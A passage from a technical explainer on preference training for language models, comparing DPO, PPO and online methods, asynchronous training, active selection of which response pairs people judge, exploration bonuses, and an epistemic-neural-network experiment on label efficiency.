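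In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that preferred responses in the dataset became less probable during training with IPO, a close relative of DPO. The lost probability has to go to other text, possibly text that nobody has judged.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example with three possible responses. The starting model splits its probability evenly between the first two and never writes the third. A rater prefers the first to the second. A policy that writes the first 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time gets a perfect DPO score because it never writes the second. Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so the example exaggerates the danger. But in a small simulation with eight possible responses,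 DPO raised the probability of one unjudged response from 11% to 23%. PPO is partly protected against this because its drift penalty applies to whatever the policy writes.

DPO also needs pairs. KTO works with single yes/no verdicts by comparing the same quantity, β × ln(p(Y)/p₀(Y)), with a reference point instead of with a second response. The reference point is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted on average. Training pushes approved responses above it and rejected ones below it, with less force on responses far from it in either direction. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Developers can weight approvals and rejections differently, which helps when one is much more common than the other.

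### Which route gets more from the same labels?

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding simple dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In two comparisons from 2024, PPO did better than DPO, though by very different margins.

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five preference datasets, capped at about 61,000 pairs, using the same starting model and labels for both methods. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points ahead on coding and 1.3 ahead on reasoning, but 2.5 behind on truthfulness. On the two human-labelled datasets, its overall lead was 0.1 and 1.2 points. With a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO scored 64.1.

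The choice of dataset mattered far more. With DPO throughout, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. A model trained on HelpSteer's 9,270 examples scored 58.0, while one trained on HH-RLHF's 158,530 scored 58.1. HelpSteer's annotators rated separate qualities of each response instead of giving an overall verdict, which fits the evidence that narrower questions get more reliable answers. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the form of the question can't explain the whole result.

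Xu and colleagues found larger differences. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%. The starting model solved 15.2% of competitive programming problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero, with the model writing meaningless fragments of code. The programming labels came from running tests, so they were much less noisy than raters' labels.

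PPO came out ahead only after a lot of tuning. On an easier set of programming problems, the starting model solved 38.6%, and basic PPO with small batches lowered this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%. Anyone who tried only the basic version would have concluded that PPO was useless for this task, and such experiences probably contributed to DPO's popularity.

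Another of their experiments helps explain why DPO falls short. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a public dataset of safety comparisons, whose responses differed considerably from the model's own. After DPO, the model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Training the starting model on safe responses from the dataset before applying DPO raised this to 71.8%. They then had this improved starting model write new responses, used a reward model to choose between them, and applied DPO to the resulting pairs. One round gave 86.7% and a second gave 99.7%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. So a large part of the problem was that DPO had been learning from another model's responses. However, repeating DPO in this way requires a reward model again, and the resulting policy still scored well below PPO's on helpfulness.

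### Why a model learns more from its own responses

The reward model is trained on the same labels that DPO uses, so it has no further information about what people want. It therefore isn't obvious that using it to score a policy's new responses should improve the policy.

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared offline and online training on four public datasets. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, acting as the simulated rater, relabelled every pair of responses. The offline method trained a policy directly on those pairs. The online method used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged the policy's own responses during training. Both methods used the same loss. At any given amount of drift from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The team then tested five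 possible explanations for the difference.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of responses | Shuffle all the data from an online run and train offline on it | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policies | Only slightly better than the starting model |
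| The separate preference model is a more accurate judge | Compare each policy's accuracy as a judge with the quality of its writing | The preference model was more accurate, but better judges weren't better writers |
| The fault lies in a loss that contrasts two responses | Imitate the better response instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policies are too small | Increase them from 770 million to 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but did not close |

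The most revealing test shuffles the data from an online run. Training on the data in its original order reproduces the run exactly, since each update is the same. The same prompts, responses and judgements lose most of their advantage in random order. The advantage comes from each pair arriving when the policy is likely to write something similar. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond a certain point.

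The offline pairs that worked best included at least one response from the starting model. Pairs of responses from two later, better versions of that model did worse, even when one response was clearly better than the other. Developers who can afford only one batch of labels should therefore have people judge responses from the model they are about to train, and be wary of downloading someone else's comparisons, however good the responses are.

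The models were small by current standards, and the rater was simulated. The comparison also matched the methods on how far the policy drifted rather than on compute, and the online method used more compute. These objections apply less to the finding about the order of the data, which comes from comparing runs on identical data.

### How labels go stale

In Tang and colleagues' online runs, people supplied no new labels after training began. A fixed preference model judged all of the policy's new responses, and it became less accurate as the policy moved away from the responses in the original dataset. This loss of accuracy is the main reason to collect more human labels during training.

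Preference labels remain accurate as the policy changes, but they become less useful for training it. If the policy has stopped rambling, a thousand comparisons between rambling and concise answers give little help in choosing between two concise ones, one of which leaves out a necessary warning. The reward model's scores for such answers are unreliable, and reinforcement learning is very effective at finding responses that are scored too high. With old pairs, DPO keeps adjusting the probabilities of responses that the policy has almost stopped producing, which only indirectly affects what it produces now.

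Developers can collect labels on three schedules. With offline collection, they gather every label before training. With periodic collection, they alternate between training and gathering labels on the latest model's responses. With online collection, labels arrive continuously while the model is being updated. (Confusingly, many papers call training "online" whenever the policy writes new responses, even if a fixed reward model does all the judging.)

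*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes an assistant trained with periodic collection. Roughly once a week, the team gave crowdworkers its latest models to talk to and compare, added the new labels to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. In a test that held the amount of comparison data equal, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained partly on comparisons from the later models to one trained only on the early comparisons. Collecting comparisons from newer models therefore improved the policy without requiring more labels.

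Periodic collection takes much more compute if every round restarts training from scratch. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 labels in ten equal rounds and retrains the reward model on everything gathered so far. It processes 10,000 labels in the first round, 20,000 in the second and so on, for a total of 550,000, or 5.5 times as many as in a single training run. With 100 rounds of 1,000, the total is over 5 million. Each round also needs its own policy training, which usually takes more compute than training the reward model. Continuing from the previous round's models with only the new labels takes less compute, but the models may then fit the latest batch and lose some of what they learned earlier. In a 2026 experiment, Google DeepMind avoided restarting by updating both the reward model and the policy continuously.

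### Keeping the processors busy

Generating responses takes up much of the time in policy training because a language model produces text one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. The two jobs also run best on different software. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a popular text-generation library produced short responses from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library. In the standard arrangement, the policy writes a batch of responses, and the next batch begins only after training has updated the weights. If each job has its own processors, one set is always idle.

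In asynchronous training, one set of processors trains the policy on the last batch of responses while another generates the next batch with a slightly older copy of the policy. As a result, every response is slightly off-policy by the time it is used for training.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how stale responses can get before training suffers. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger model as the simulated rater. Each run had 256 updates of 512 responses each. They varied how many updates the model made before writing new responses, from one, which is fully on-policy, to 64, which means it wrote new responses only four times in the run.

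PPO did best when fully on-policy and almost as well with two updates per batch, but its win rate fell steadily with more updates. Training on older responses mostly slowed PPO down. At a given distance from the starting model, the win rate was about the same whatever the age of the responses, but policies trained on older ones had moved less far by the end of training.

Online DPO tolerated staleness best. It has the policy write two responses, uses the reward model to pick the better one, and applies the DPO loss to the pair. It was the only method to learn a reasonable amount with 64 updates per batch. DPO has trouble with other models' responses, but even the oldest responses here came from a recent version of the same policy. Larger policies also tolerated staleness better, and with 2.8 billion parameters even the stalest setting came close to the best result. A larger reward model did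 not have this effect.

Asynchronous training on responses only one step old matched the quality of the standard arrangement and was about 25% faster for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It was about 40% faster for an 8-billion-parameter general chatbot, whose quality GPT-4 judged, and 68% faster for a small model learning school maths. The reward model stays fixed throughout, so this doesn't reduce the number of labels, but faster policy training makes it more practical to go back to raters often.

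Later systems for larger models take the same approach. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports a negligible loss from training on older responses if training corrects for their age, and *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) found training stable when the model copy that generates responses was refreshed every one to four updates. It is still a problem that some responses take far longer to generate than others, as Lambert notes of reasoning models. GRPO makes this worse because it can't calculate any advantages until the whole group is finished, and by then the quick responses have aged. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to remove this delay. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a way to overlap generation and training while staying strictly on-policy.

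The usual correction for age is to multiply each response's influence by the ratio of its probability now to its probability when the policy wrote it. Old responses then represent, on average, what the current policy would write. The trouble is that these ratios can become enormous. If every token of a 100-token response has become 5% more probable, the ratio for the whole response is 131. Statisticians measure the damage with the effective sample size:

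effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 131, the effective sample size is about 3, so the batch of 100 is worth about as much as three responses. PPO's cap prevents one response from dominating the update, but also discards some of what that response could contribute. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted unstable training. Its method takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low, and remained stable on maths and reasoning tasks with responses 128 updates old. Researchers are still proposing other corrections, such as *COPC* (2026).

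*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equalled or beat GRPO on competition maths and code with fewer samples. This only appears to contradict the 2024 work on fresh responses, because a maths checker stays equally accurate however much the policy changes, while a reward model trained on people's preferences does not. Better algorithms can largely correct for old responses, but updating old preferences requires asking people again. The newer results therefore suggest that training could use less compute, but they provide little evidence about how often to refresh human labels.

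### What more data and computing buy

Faster training makes it easier to train for longer on the same labels, but the gains may be limited. Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models ranging from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, on a mixture of chat, maths and code. They concluded that RLHF gains much less from extra computing than the original training on text does.

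The policy improved most early in training. After that, more training data raised the reward but barely improved the results. Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one helped noticeably, but sampling 16 added little and lowered scores on a test of general chat. Larger policies also gained less than smaller ones when the reward model stayed the same size. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts used in policy training rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, apparently because good prompts are scarce.

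Better reward models also help less than one would expect. Ivison and colleagues tested theirs by having each one pick the best of 16 responses from the untrained policy. The 13-billion-parameter reward model raised the average score by 5.8 points, and the 70-billion-parameter one by 10.3. But policies trained against them averaged 62.2 with the smaller model and 62.8 with the larger, so the larger model's clear advantage in recognising good responses barely improved the trained policy. Hou and colleagues saw the same shortfall and suspect that the cause is either the training algorithms or errors in the reward model.

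More labels can still be worth buying despite these results. The weak returns in Hou and colleagues' study came from training the policy for longer on more prompts, with the reward model fixed. Giving the reward model more training data made it better at picking good responses, and new prompts helped more than additional responses to the same prompts. More than half of their data was maths and code, where a label records whether an answer is correct, so the size of the benefit may differ for matters of taste. But a developer who can pay for another 10,000 comparisons has some reason to spread them over 10,000 prompts. For training the policy, Hou and colleagues advise using a moderate number of good prompts, with four to eight responses to each.

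## Choosing which questions to put to people

A developer with a million prompts and enough money for 10,000 comparisons has to leave nearly all the prompts unjudged. Drawing the 10,000 at random is simple, but it spends some of the money on comparisons whose results the reward model could already predict. Active selection means choosing which prompts or pairs of responses to have judged. If this works, fewer labels give the same improvement, but a model has to process many candidates for every pair that a person judges.

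### From 2,048 candidates to 128 questions

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, built a selection loop around DPO. When they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, each round had four steps:

1. Draw 2,048 posts at random and have the current policy write two summaries of each.
2. Score every pair for how much a label on it is likely to teach the policy.
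3. Have a rater judge only the 128 pairs with the highest scores.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones and train the original model on all of them with DPO.

The next round begins with summaries from the newly trained policy, so the new labels are on-policy. Retraining from the original model each round takes a lot of compute, which Muldrew and colleagues accept because they assume labels cost more. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses a similar loop but can generate several pairs for each prompt, so the score also determines which responses people compare.

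Researchers largely agree on this loop. They disagree about the score, to the point that two well-known methods pick opposite pairs.

### Scores that need only one model

One possible score is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely its responses to a prompt vary. Muldrew and colleagues estimated it by sampling eight responses and averaging their log-probabilities, with the sign reversed:

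entropy ≈ −(ln p(Y₁) + ln p(Y₂) + … + ln p(Y₈)) / 8

A policy that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that picks evenly among 1,000 answers has an entropy of 6.9. But a policy can have high entropy even when its answers match what people like. A request for a poem has countless reasonable answers, so entropy will be high even if every poem the policy writes would suit the reader. Long answers also raise entropy, because every extra token makes a response less probable. In the experiments, choosing prompts by entropy alone did about as well as choosing at random.

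The predicted reward gap is closer to what matters. A policy trained with DPO doubles as a reward model, so it gives each response in a pair a reward, and a large gap between the two is a confident prediction of the rater's choice. Muldrew and colleagues asked about the pairs with the largest gaps. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, asked about small ones. (The two are easy to mix up. *CoAct* (2026) uses the method of Muldrew and colleagues as a baseline, but describes it as picking the pairs with the lowest certainty, which is the reverse of what they did.)

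The case for large gaps is that they can expose confident mistakes. DPO scales each update by the probability it had given to the response that the rater rejected. If the policy gives one response a 90% chance of winning, the factor is 0.1 when the rater agrees and 0.9 when the rater disagrees. For a pair at 50%, the factor is 0.5 either way. Suppose the policy is wrong on a share q of its 90% predictions. The average factor is then

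0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

which is above 0.5 only if q is more than a half. By this measure, confident predictions are better questions than toss-ups only when the policy gets most of them wrong. If its confidence is accurate, it gets 10% of them wrong, and the average factor is just 0.18. (The size of an update also depends on how much the two responses differ, which may favour large gaps.) The method therefore looks best suited to weak models early in training.

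Muldrew and colleagues tested the large-gap rule in roughly that setting. They used models with about 800 million parameters and GPT-4 as the rater, and repeated every run nine times. When the models were trained to finish film reviews positively, the rule gave a win rate of 82% over the starting model with 256 labels, compared with 76% for random choice. Its lead fell to 3 points with 512 labels and 2 points with 768. Filtering the prompts by entropy first gave 89% with 512 labels, slightly above the 88% that random choice reached with 768, so this combination saved about a third of the labels. On summarization, models trained with the large-gap rule won 60% of comparisons with human-written summaries after 512 labels, against 56% for random choice. The pairs the rule chose did include many confident mistakes.

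The first batch of 128 labels made no difference in either task. Before training, a DPO policy is identical to its starting model and gives every response a reward of zero, so there are no differences in reward to rank.

Ji and colleagues went through a dataset of about 62,000 response pairs in batches. They requested a label when their 7-billion-parameter policy predicted a gap below 1.5, meaning that neither response had more than an 82% predicted chance of winning. Otherwise, they trained the policy on its own prediction as if a rater had made that choice. (The formula in the paper has the inequality reversed, but the text and label counts match this description.) With 32,000 labels, the policy averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO using all 62,000.

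This apparent halving of the labels needed is overstated, because ordinary DPO had already reached 58.6 after 35,700 labels. The remaining advantage came entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the other five benchmarks, the policy that chose its questions averaged 61.7, against 62.0 for ordinary DPO. The gain also doesn't seem to have come from the choice of questions. When Ji and colleagues discarded the confident pairs instead of letting the policy label them, the average was no higher than 58.5, even with 43,000 labels.

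A policy that labels its own data can also reinforce its own errors. With a lower threshold, the method used only 16,000 requested labels, and the policy's score on school maths problems fell from 27.9 before this training to 20.4. The method is an early, rough version of sending the hard cases to people and leaving the rest to a model.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model may predict 50% because people are split, or because it hasn't yet learned what they prefer. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. More labels can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, and a single prediction doesn't show which kind is present.

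To help separate them, a developer can train an ensemble of reward models on the same labels, each from a different random start. The models' predictions tend to agree where the labels are enough to determine the answer and differ where they aren't. The table shows four reward models' predictions of the chance that a rater picks the first response in each of three imaginary pairs.

| Pair | Four predictions | Mean | Variance | Rule that favours it |
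|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good poems | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Small gap |
| A joke and a serious reply, in a setting the labels don't cover | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | Small gap or disagreement |
| A clear answer and a rambling one | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Large gap |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which for the second pair is 0.4², or 0.16. A rule based on small gaps uses only the mean, so it treats the first two pairs as equally useful. But whichever poem the rater picks, the label fits all four models equally well, so it carries no information about which models are right. If the rater picks the joke, the models that predicted 0.9 had given that choice nine times the probability that the other two had. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now put 90% of their trust in the models that predicted 0.9. In the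 units used earlier for rater errors, this label carries about 0.53 bits of information about which models are right.

Selecting questions by disagreement can fail in the third row. If all four models are confidently wrong, the variance is zero and nobody asks the question, whereas the large-gap rule might select it. Reward models trained from the same starting model on the same labels are quite likely to make the same mistakes. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose video clips by ensemble disagreement and found that it made the results worse on some tasks. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment also uses ensemble disagreement, with a policy that changes continuously.

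The theory behind Ji and colleagues' method also concerns epistemic uncertainty. It assumes a simplified setting in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and the best response always beats the next best by at least Δ. Their algorithm requests a label only when past comparisons give little information about the features on which two responses differ. They prove that it needs at most on the order of d²/Δ² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many rounds it runs. But for language models they replaced this test for requesting labels with the predicted gap, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and they acknowledge that the proof doesn't carry over.

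### Prompts whose answers differ

A selection rule can also score whole prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write five responses to each prompt and used one existing reward model to predict the preference between each pair of responses. A prompt's preference variance is the variance of these predictions across pairs, so it does not measure disagreement between models.

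If a model is asked whether it is an AI assistant, it will write five versions of yes, so every comparison will be close to 50% and the variance will be close to zero. If it is asked how to hack a computer, it might refuse three times and comply twice. Suppose each refusal scores 3 points more than each compliant answer. The prediction is then 95% for the six comparisons between a refusal and a compliant answer, and 50% for the other four. The variance is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.5)², or about 0.12, out of a maximum of 0.25.

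Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update from a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. A prompt with almost no preference variance can therefore change the policy very little. High variance allows a large update but doesn't guarantee one.

In one experiment, researchers trained two models on each of two datasets, using either the half of the prompts whose responses varied most in reward or a random half. Training on the high-variance half raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 0.2 to 3.4 points over the random half. It also beat choosing prompts by the largest reward gap between any two responses, by 1 to 2 points in unadjusted win rate. In the comparison with a random half, however, the reward model that chose the prompts also supplied the labels, which favored the high-variance method.

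Guo and colleagues also trained a model on existing labels for the top 10% of prompts in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts. It scored 34.3, while a model trained on the full dataset scored 32.5. They call these labels human, though UltraFeedback is better known for ratings written by GPT-4. The comparison is with the full dataset, not a random 10%, so it doesn't show that choosing prompts this way takes a tenth as many labels as choosing them at random. In the ordinary DPO run by Ji and colleagues, the last 26,000 labels added less than 0.1 points, so a random tenth of UltraFeedback might also have done well.

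### Getting the policy to try something new

These rules can only choose among responses that the policy writes. If it almost never gives a one-line answer, no scoring rule will reveal that people would have liked one. Exploration bonuses change what the policy writes by adding a term to the training objective that favours responses of uncertain quality. This method optimistically treats an unfamiliar response as if it were as good as the evidence still allows, and labels then show whether it is good.

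XPO is an influential method of this kind. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that XPO and its relatives don't track what people have already compared, so a policy may drop a promising kind of response after a few unlucky labels. The paper's method, DEPO, calculates a bonus from the history of comparisons.

DEPO describes each response by 512 numbers taken from inside the language model. Write d for the difference between the two responses' lists of numbers, and V for a matrix that adds up the same differences over all past comparisons. The bonus is

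bonus = c × √(dᵀV⁻¹d)

where c sets its overall strength. For a single direction of difference, such as formal against casual, the formula is simple. If V starts at 1 and each past comparison along that direction adds 1, then after n comparisons the bonus is c/√(1 + n). It falls to half its initial value after three comparisons and to a tenth after 99. This estimates epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble. It also helps with near-duplicates, which can fill a batch of top-scoring pairs, because one label lowers the bonus for every similar pair. However, the formula gives the same bonus to differences that people don't care about.

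Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using a reward model to simulate the human rater. The same reward model produced the win rates below, which are percentages on a broad set of prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a different judge. POPO is another method that adds a bonus.

| Method | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | AlpacaEval 2.0, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
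| DPO | 87.1 | 91.2 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 88.0 | 91.6 | 38.2 |
| POPO | 89.1 | 92.4 | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 89.5 | 92.8 | 41.6 |

DEPO's lead of more than 5 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 is substantial, but the saving in labels is more modest. No method's win rate after two rounds matched DPO's after three, so even the best bonus saved less than one round of labels out of three. DEPO also did best at programming, where the labels came from tests. It solved 62.5% of easy problems, compared with 57.6% for DPO and 58.4% for XPO.

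*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) uses two small examples to show that optimism can also lead to useless questions. In the first, there are three possible answers, of which A is worth 1 point and B and C are worth nothing. A method called VPO measures its uncertainty about every answer relative to a fixed benchmark, here A. Suppose the first comparison is between B and C. Nobody knows how either compares with A, so both get a large bonus, and the policy almost stops writing A. People then compare B with C again and again, without learning how either compares with A. If β, which limits drift, is 0.1 and rewards can't exceed 1, there is at least a 16% chance that this goes on for about 11,000 rounds.

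One remedy, comparing each new response with one from the starting model, can produce labels that barely distinguish between good answers. Li and Yan interpret XPO as working this way. In their second example, the starting model nearly always gives a terrible answer worth 0 points. Two better answers, worth 10 and 8 points, would beat it 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, so their labels would be almost identical. Compared directly, the 10-point answer would beat the 8-point one 88% of the time. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the latest policy with one from the version just before it, and prove that this avoids both problems when there is a single prompt and a fixed list of answers. Results were also better without the starting model in experiments with DEPO, where comparing two responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5%, against 91.7% when one response came from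 the previous policy and the other from the starting model.

### Random choice is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on newer models. It used the combined rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which selects the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. The four models trained had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Three open reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served in turn as the judge. Each policy generated new responses throughout training, and active and random selection used the same number of labels.

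There was no consistent gain. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows the win rates for those six, as the percentage of comparisons won against the model before preference training.

| Task | Judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 |
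| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 | 49.1 |

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn most of what they need in their original training, so preference training mainly adjusts their style, and almost any sample of their own responses will do. This may be right, but it would explain equal results better than worse ones. Another possible explanation is that a capable policy's confident predictions, those with large gaps, are usually correct, so a rule that selects them uses its labels to confirm what the policy already predicts. Muldrew and colleagues used weaker models trained on only a few hundred labels, so there were more confident mistakes to find.

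Active selection can't be relied on to prevent a model from losing general ability. It did seem to protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, in the harmlessness task. With a safety-trained reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks under random choice and nothing under active selection. Results varied so widely across the three random-choice runs that one probably collapsed while the others were fine. In one such collapse, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none, yet the judge still scored the empty responses above the original model's more than 70% of the time. On general instructions, models also collapsed under active selection. With one judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random choice.

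Selection was also slower. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, about 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds with random choice. The difference matters a great deal when an AI judge answers almost instantly, but much less when people do the judging. If a cycle collects 64 labels, the batch size in these experiments, people need about 53 minutes to provide them at 50 seconds each, so three more minutes of computing adds little to the total time. With human raters, the stronger objection to this rule is that it didn't improve the models.

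The study tests only one selection rule, uses only AI judges and covers models of no more than 7 billion parameters. It doesn't test ensemble disagreement or coverage bonuses, which target epistemic uncertainty more directly. None of these experiments with language models measured how long people take to judge the chosen pairs. This matters most for small-gap rules, which select near-ties that may take people longest to judge.

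### A few questions about one person

Choosing questions carefully makes more sense when there is less to learn. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats one user's taste as a weighted mixture of a few base rewards that all users share. If the base rewards were warmth and brevity, for example, the user's reward for a response would be

reward = w₁ × warmth + w₂ × brevity

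and only w₁ and w₂ would be unknown. The first question is a random prompt with two responses. After each answer, the method re-estimates the weights from everything the user has said so far, then picks the prompt and pair that score highest on a measure of the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose a user is equally likely to care only about warmth (a weight of 2 on warmth and 0 on brevity) or only about brevity (the reverse). One response is a point warmer and the other a point briefer. A user who cares about warmth picks the warmer one 88% of the time, and one who cares about brevity picks it 12% of the time. One answer raises the probability of the preference it matches from 50% to 88%, and a second that agrees raises it to 98%. In many randomly drawn pairs, one response is both warmer and briefer. If it is a point better on each, both kinds of user pick it 88% of the time, so the answer doesn't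 help identify which kind this user is.

Real users have more than two possible sets of weights, so learning them takes more questions than this, but each answer still helps with every future prompt. With a general reward model, a label on a poem helps little with a tax question. This approach also measures people's differences, whereas a shared reward model would have to average over them.

The number of base rewards has to be small enough for a short set of questions to determine the weights. The paper suggests finding the point at which adding more base rewards explains little more of the variation between users. Performance levelled off at about the same point. The paper acknowledges that for some users the method may find no direction that improves on the ordinary response. It also can't learn a taste that no mixture of the base rewards describes, however well it chooses the questions.

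## A 2026 experiment that combines continuous updates with uncertainty-guided questions

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind claim a far larger saving in labels than the selection rules above achieved. In a simulated experiment, their policy trained on fewer than 20,000 labels did as well as one trained offline on 200,000. They also extrapolate to a 1,000-fold saving for a developer with a million labels, but that figure deserves much less trust than the tenfold saving they measured.

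The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Prompts came in batches of 64 from the pool of 200,000, and the Gemini-based simulated rater made one choice per prompt. Win rates are measured against the policy before this training. The team compared four methods.

| Method | Models change | The rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels are in | Two responses from the starting policy |
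| Periodic | After every 400 batches (25,600 labels) | Two responses from the latest policy |
| Online | After every batch of 64 labels | A random two of sixteen responses from the current policy |
| Information-directed | After every batch of 64 labels | The two of sixteen responses whose comparison is most uncertain |

The periodic method retrains both models from their starting points in each round, using all the data gathered so far. With 200,000 labels, there are about eight rounds.

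Every prompt in a batch gets one judgement, and the information-directed method chooses only which two responses the rater sees.

### One batch, step by step

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, 100 versions of the reward model predict the rater's choice, and the pair whose predictions have the largest variance goes to the rater.
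3. The 64 choices update the reward model.
4. The reward model scores the responses again, and the policy learns from two pairs per prompt: the pair that the rater judged, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen.
5. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of another 64 prompts, which no rater sees. It learns from the reward model's top and bottom responses to each prompt, and from the second-highest and second-lowest.

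For every pair that the rater judges, the policy also learns from about three that only the reward model has judged. The policy generates 32 responses for every label. This is worthwhile if labels are expensive and computing is cheap, but not if an AI judge supplies the labels for almost nothing.

### The epistemic neural network

The 100 versions in step 2 make up an epistemic neural network. An ordinary reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. An epistemic neural network also takes an index, Z, and returns a different reward for each value of Z. The spread of those rewards estimates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels can reduce. The simplest example is an ensemble, where Z is the number of the member to use.

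Training 100 copies of a 9-billion-parameter model would be impractical, so the versions share one large network. It processes the prompt and response, and 100 small heads each compute a reward from its output. All the heads together add well under 5% to the number of parameters. A separate head, Z = 0, provides the single best estimate of the reward, used to train the policy.

Each of the 100 heads adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. The random networks keep the heads' predictions from converging too early. Suppose the labels show that one kind of response should score 1 point higher than another. A head whose random network gives a difference of +0.6 learns to add 0.4, a head whose random network gives −0.6 learns to add 1.6, and both then predict a 73% chance that a rater prefers the better response. On a kind of comparison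 that no rater has made, no labels correct the random networks, so the same differences of +0.6 and −0.6 leave one head predicting 65% and the other 35%.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, tested whether this sort of disagreement is informative by predicting several labels together. In the earlier example of the joke and the serious reply, half the reward models predict 90% for the joke and half predict 10%. A single reward model that predicts 50% gives a 25% chance that two raters in a row pick the joke. The ensemble gives 41% (half of 0.9² plus half of 0.1²), because a first vote for the joke is evidence that the second will go the same way. In the paper's tests, the ensemble predicted individual labels about as well as the single model did, but it was much better at predicting them jointly.

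Asghari and colleagues give examples of the pairs their rule picks. One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." The second pair is clearly the better question. But these examples come from the reward model before the experiment's first label, when all the small networks were still random, so the variance mostly reflects how differently the large network represents the two responses. Some of the benefit may therefore come from not asking people to choose between two wordings of the same answer, which a rule that needs much less computation could also avoid. None of the four methods tests this.

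### The small positive constant

For a response Y and its rival Y′, write p for the reward model's predicted chance that the rater prefers Y. The policy update is

change in weights = (p − ½ + ε) × gradient of ln(probability of Y) − β × gradient of drift

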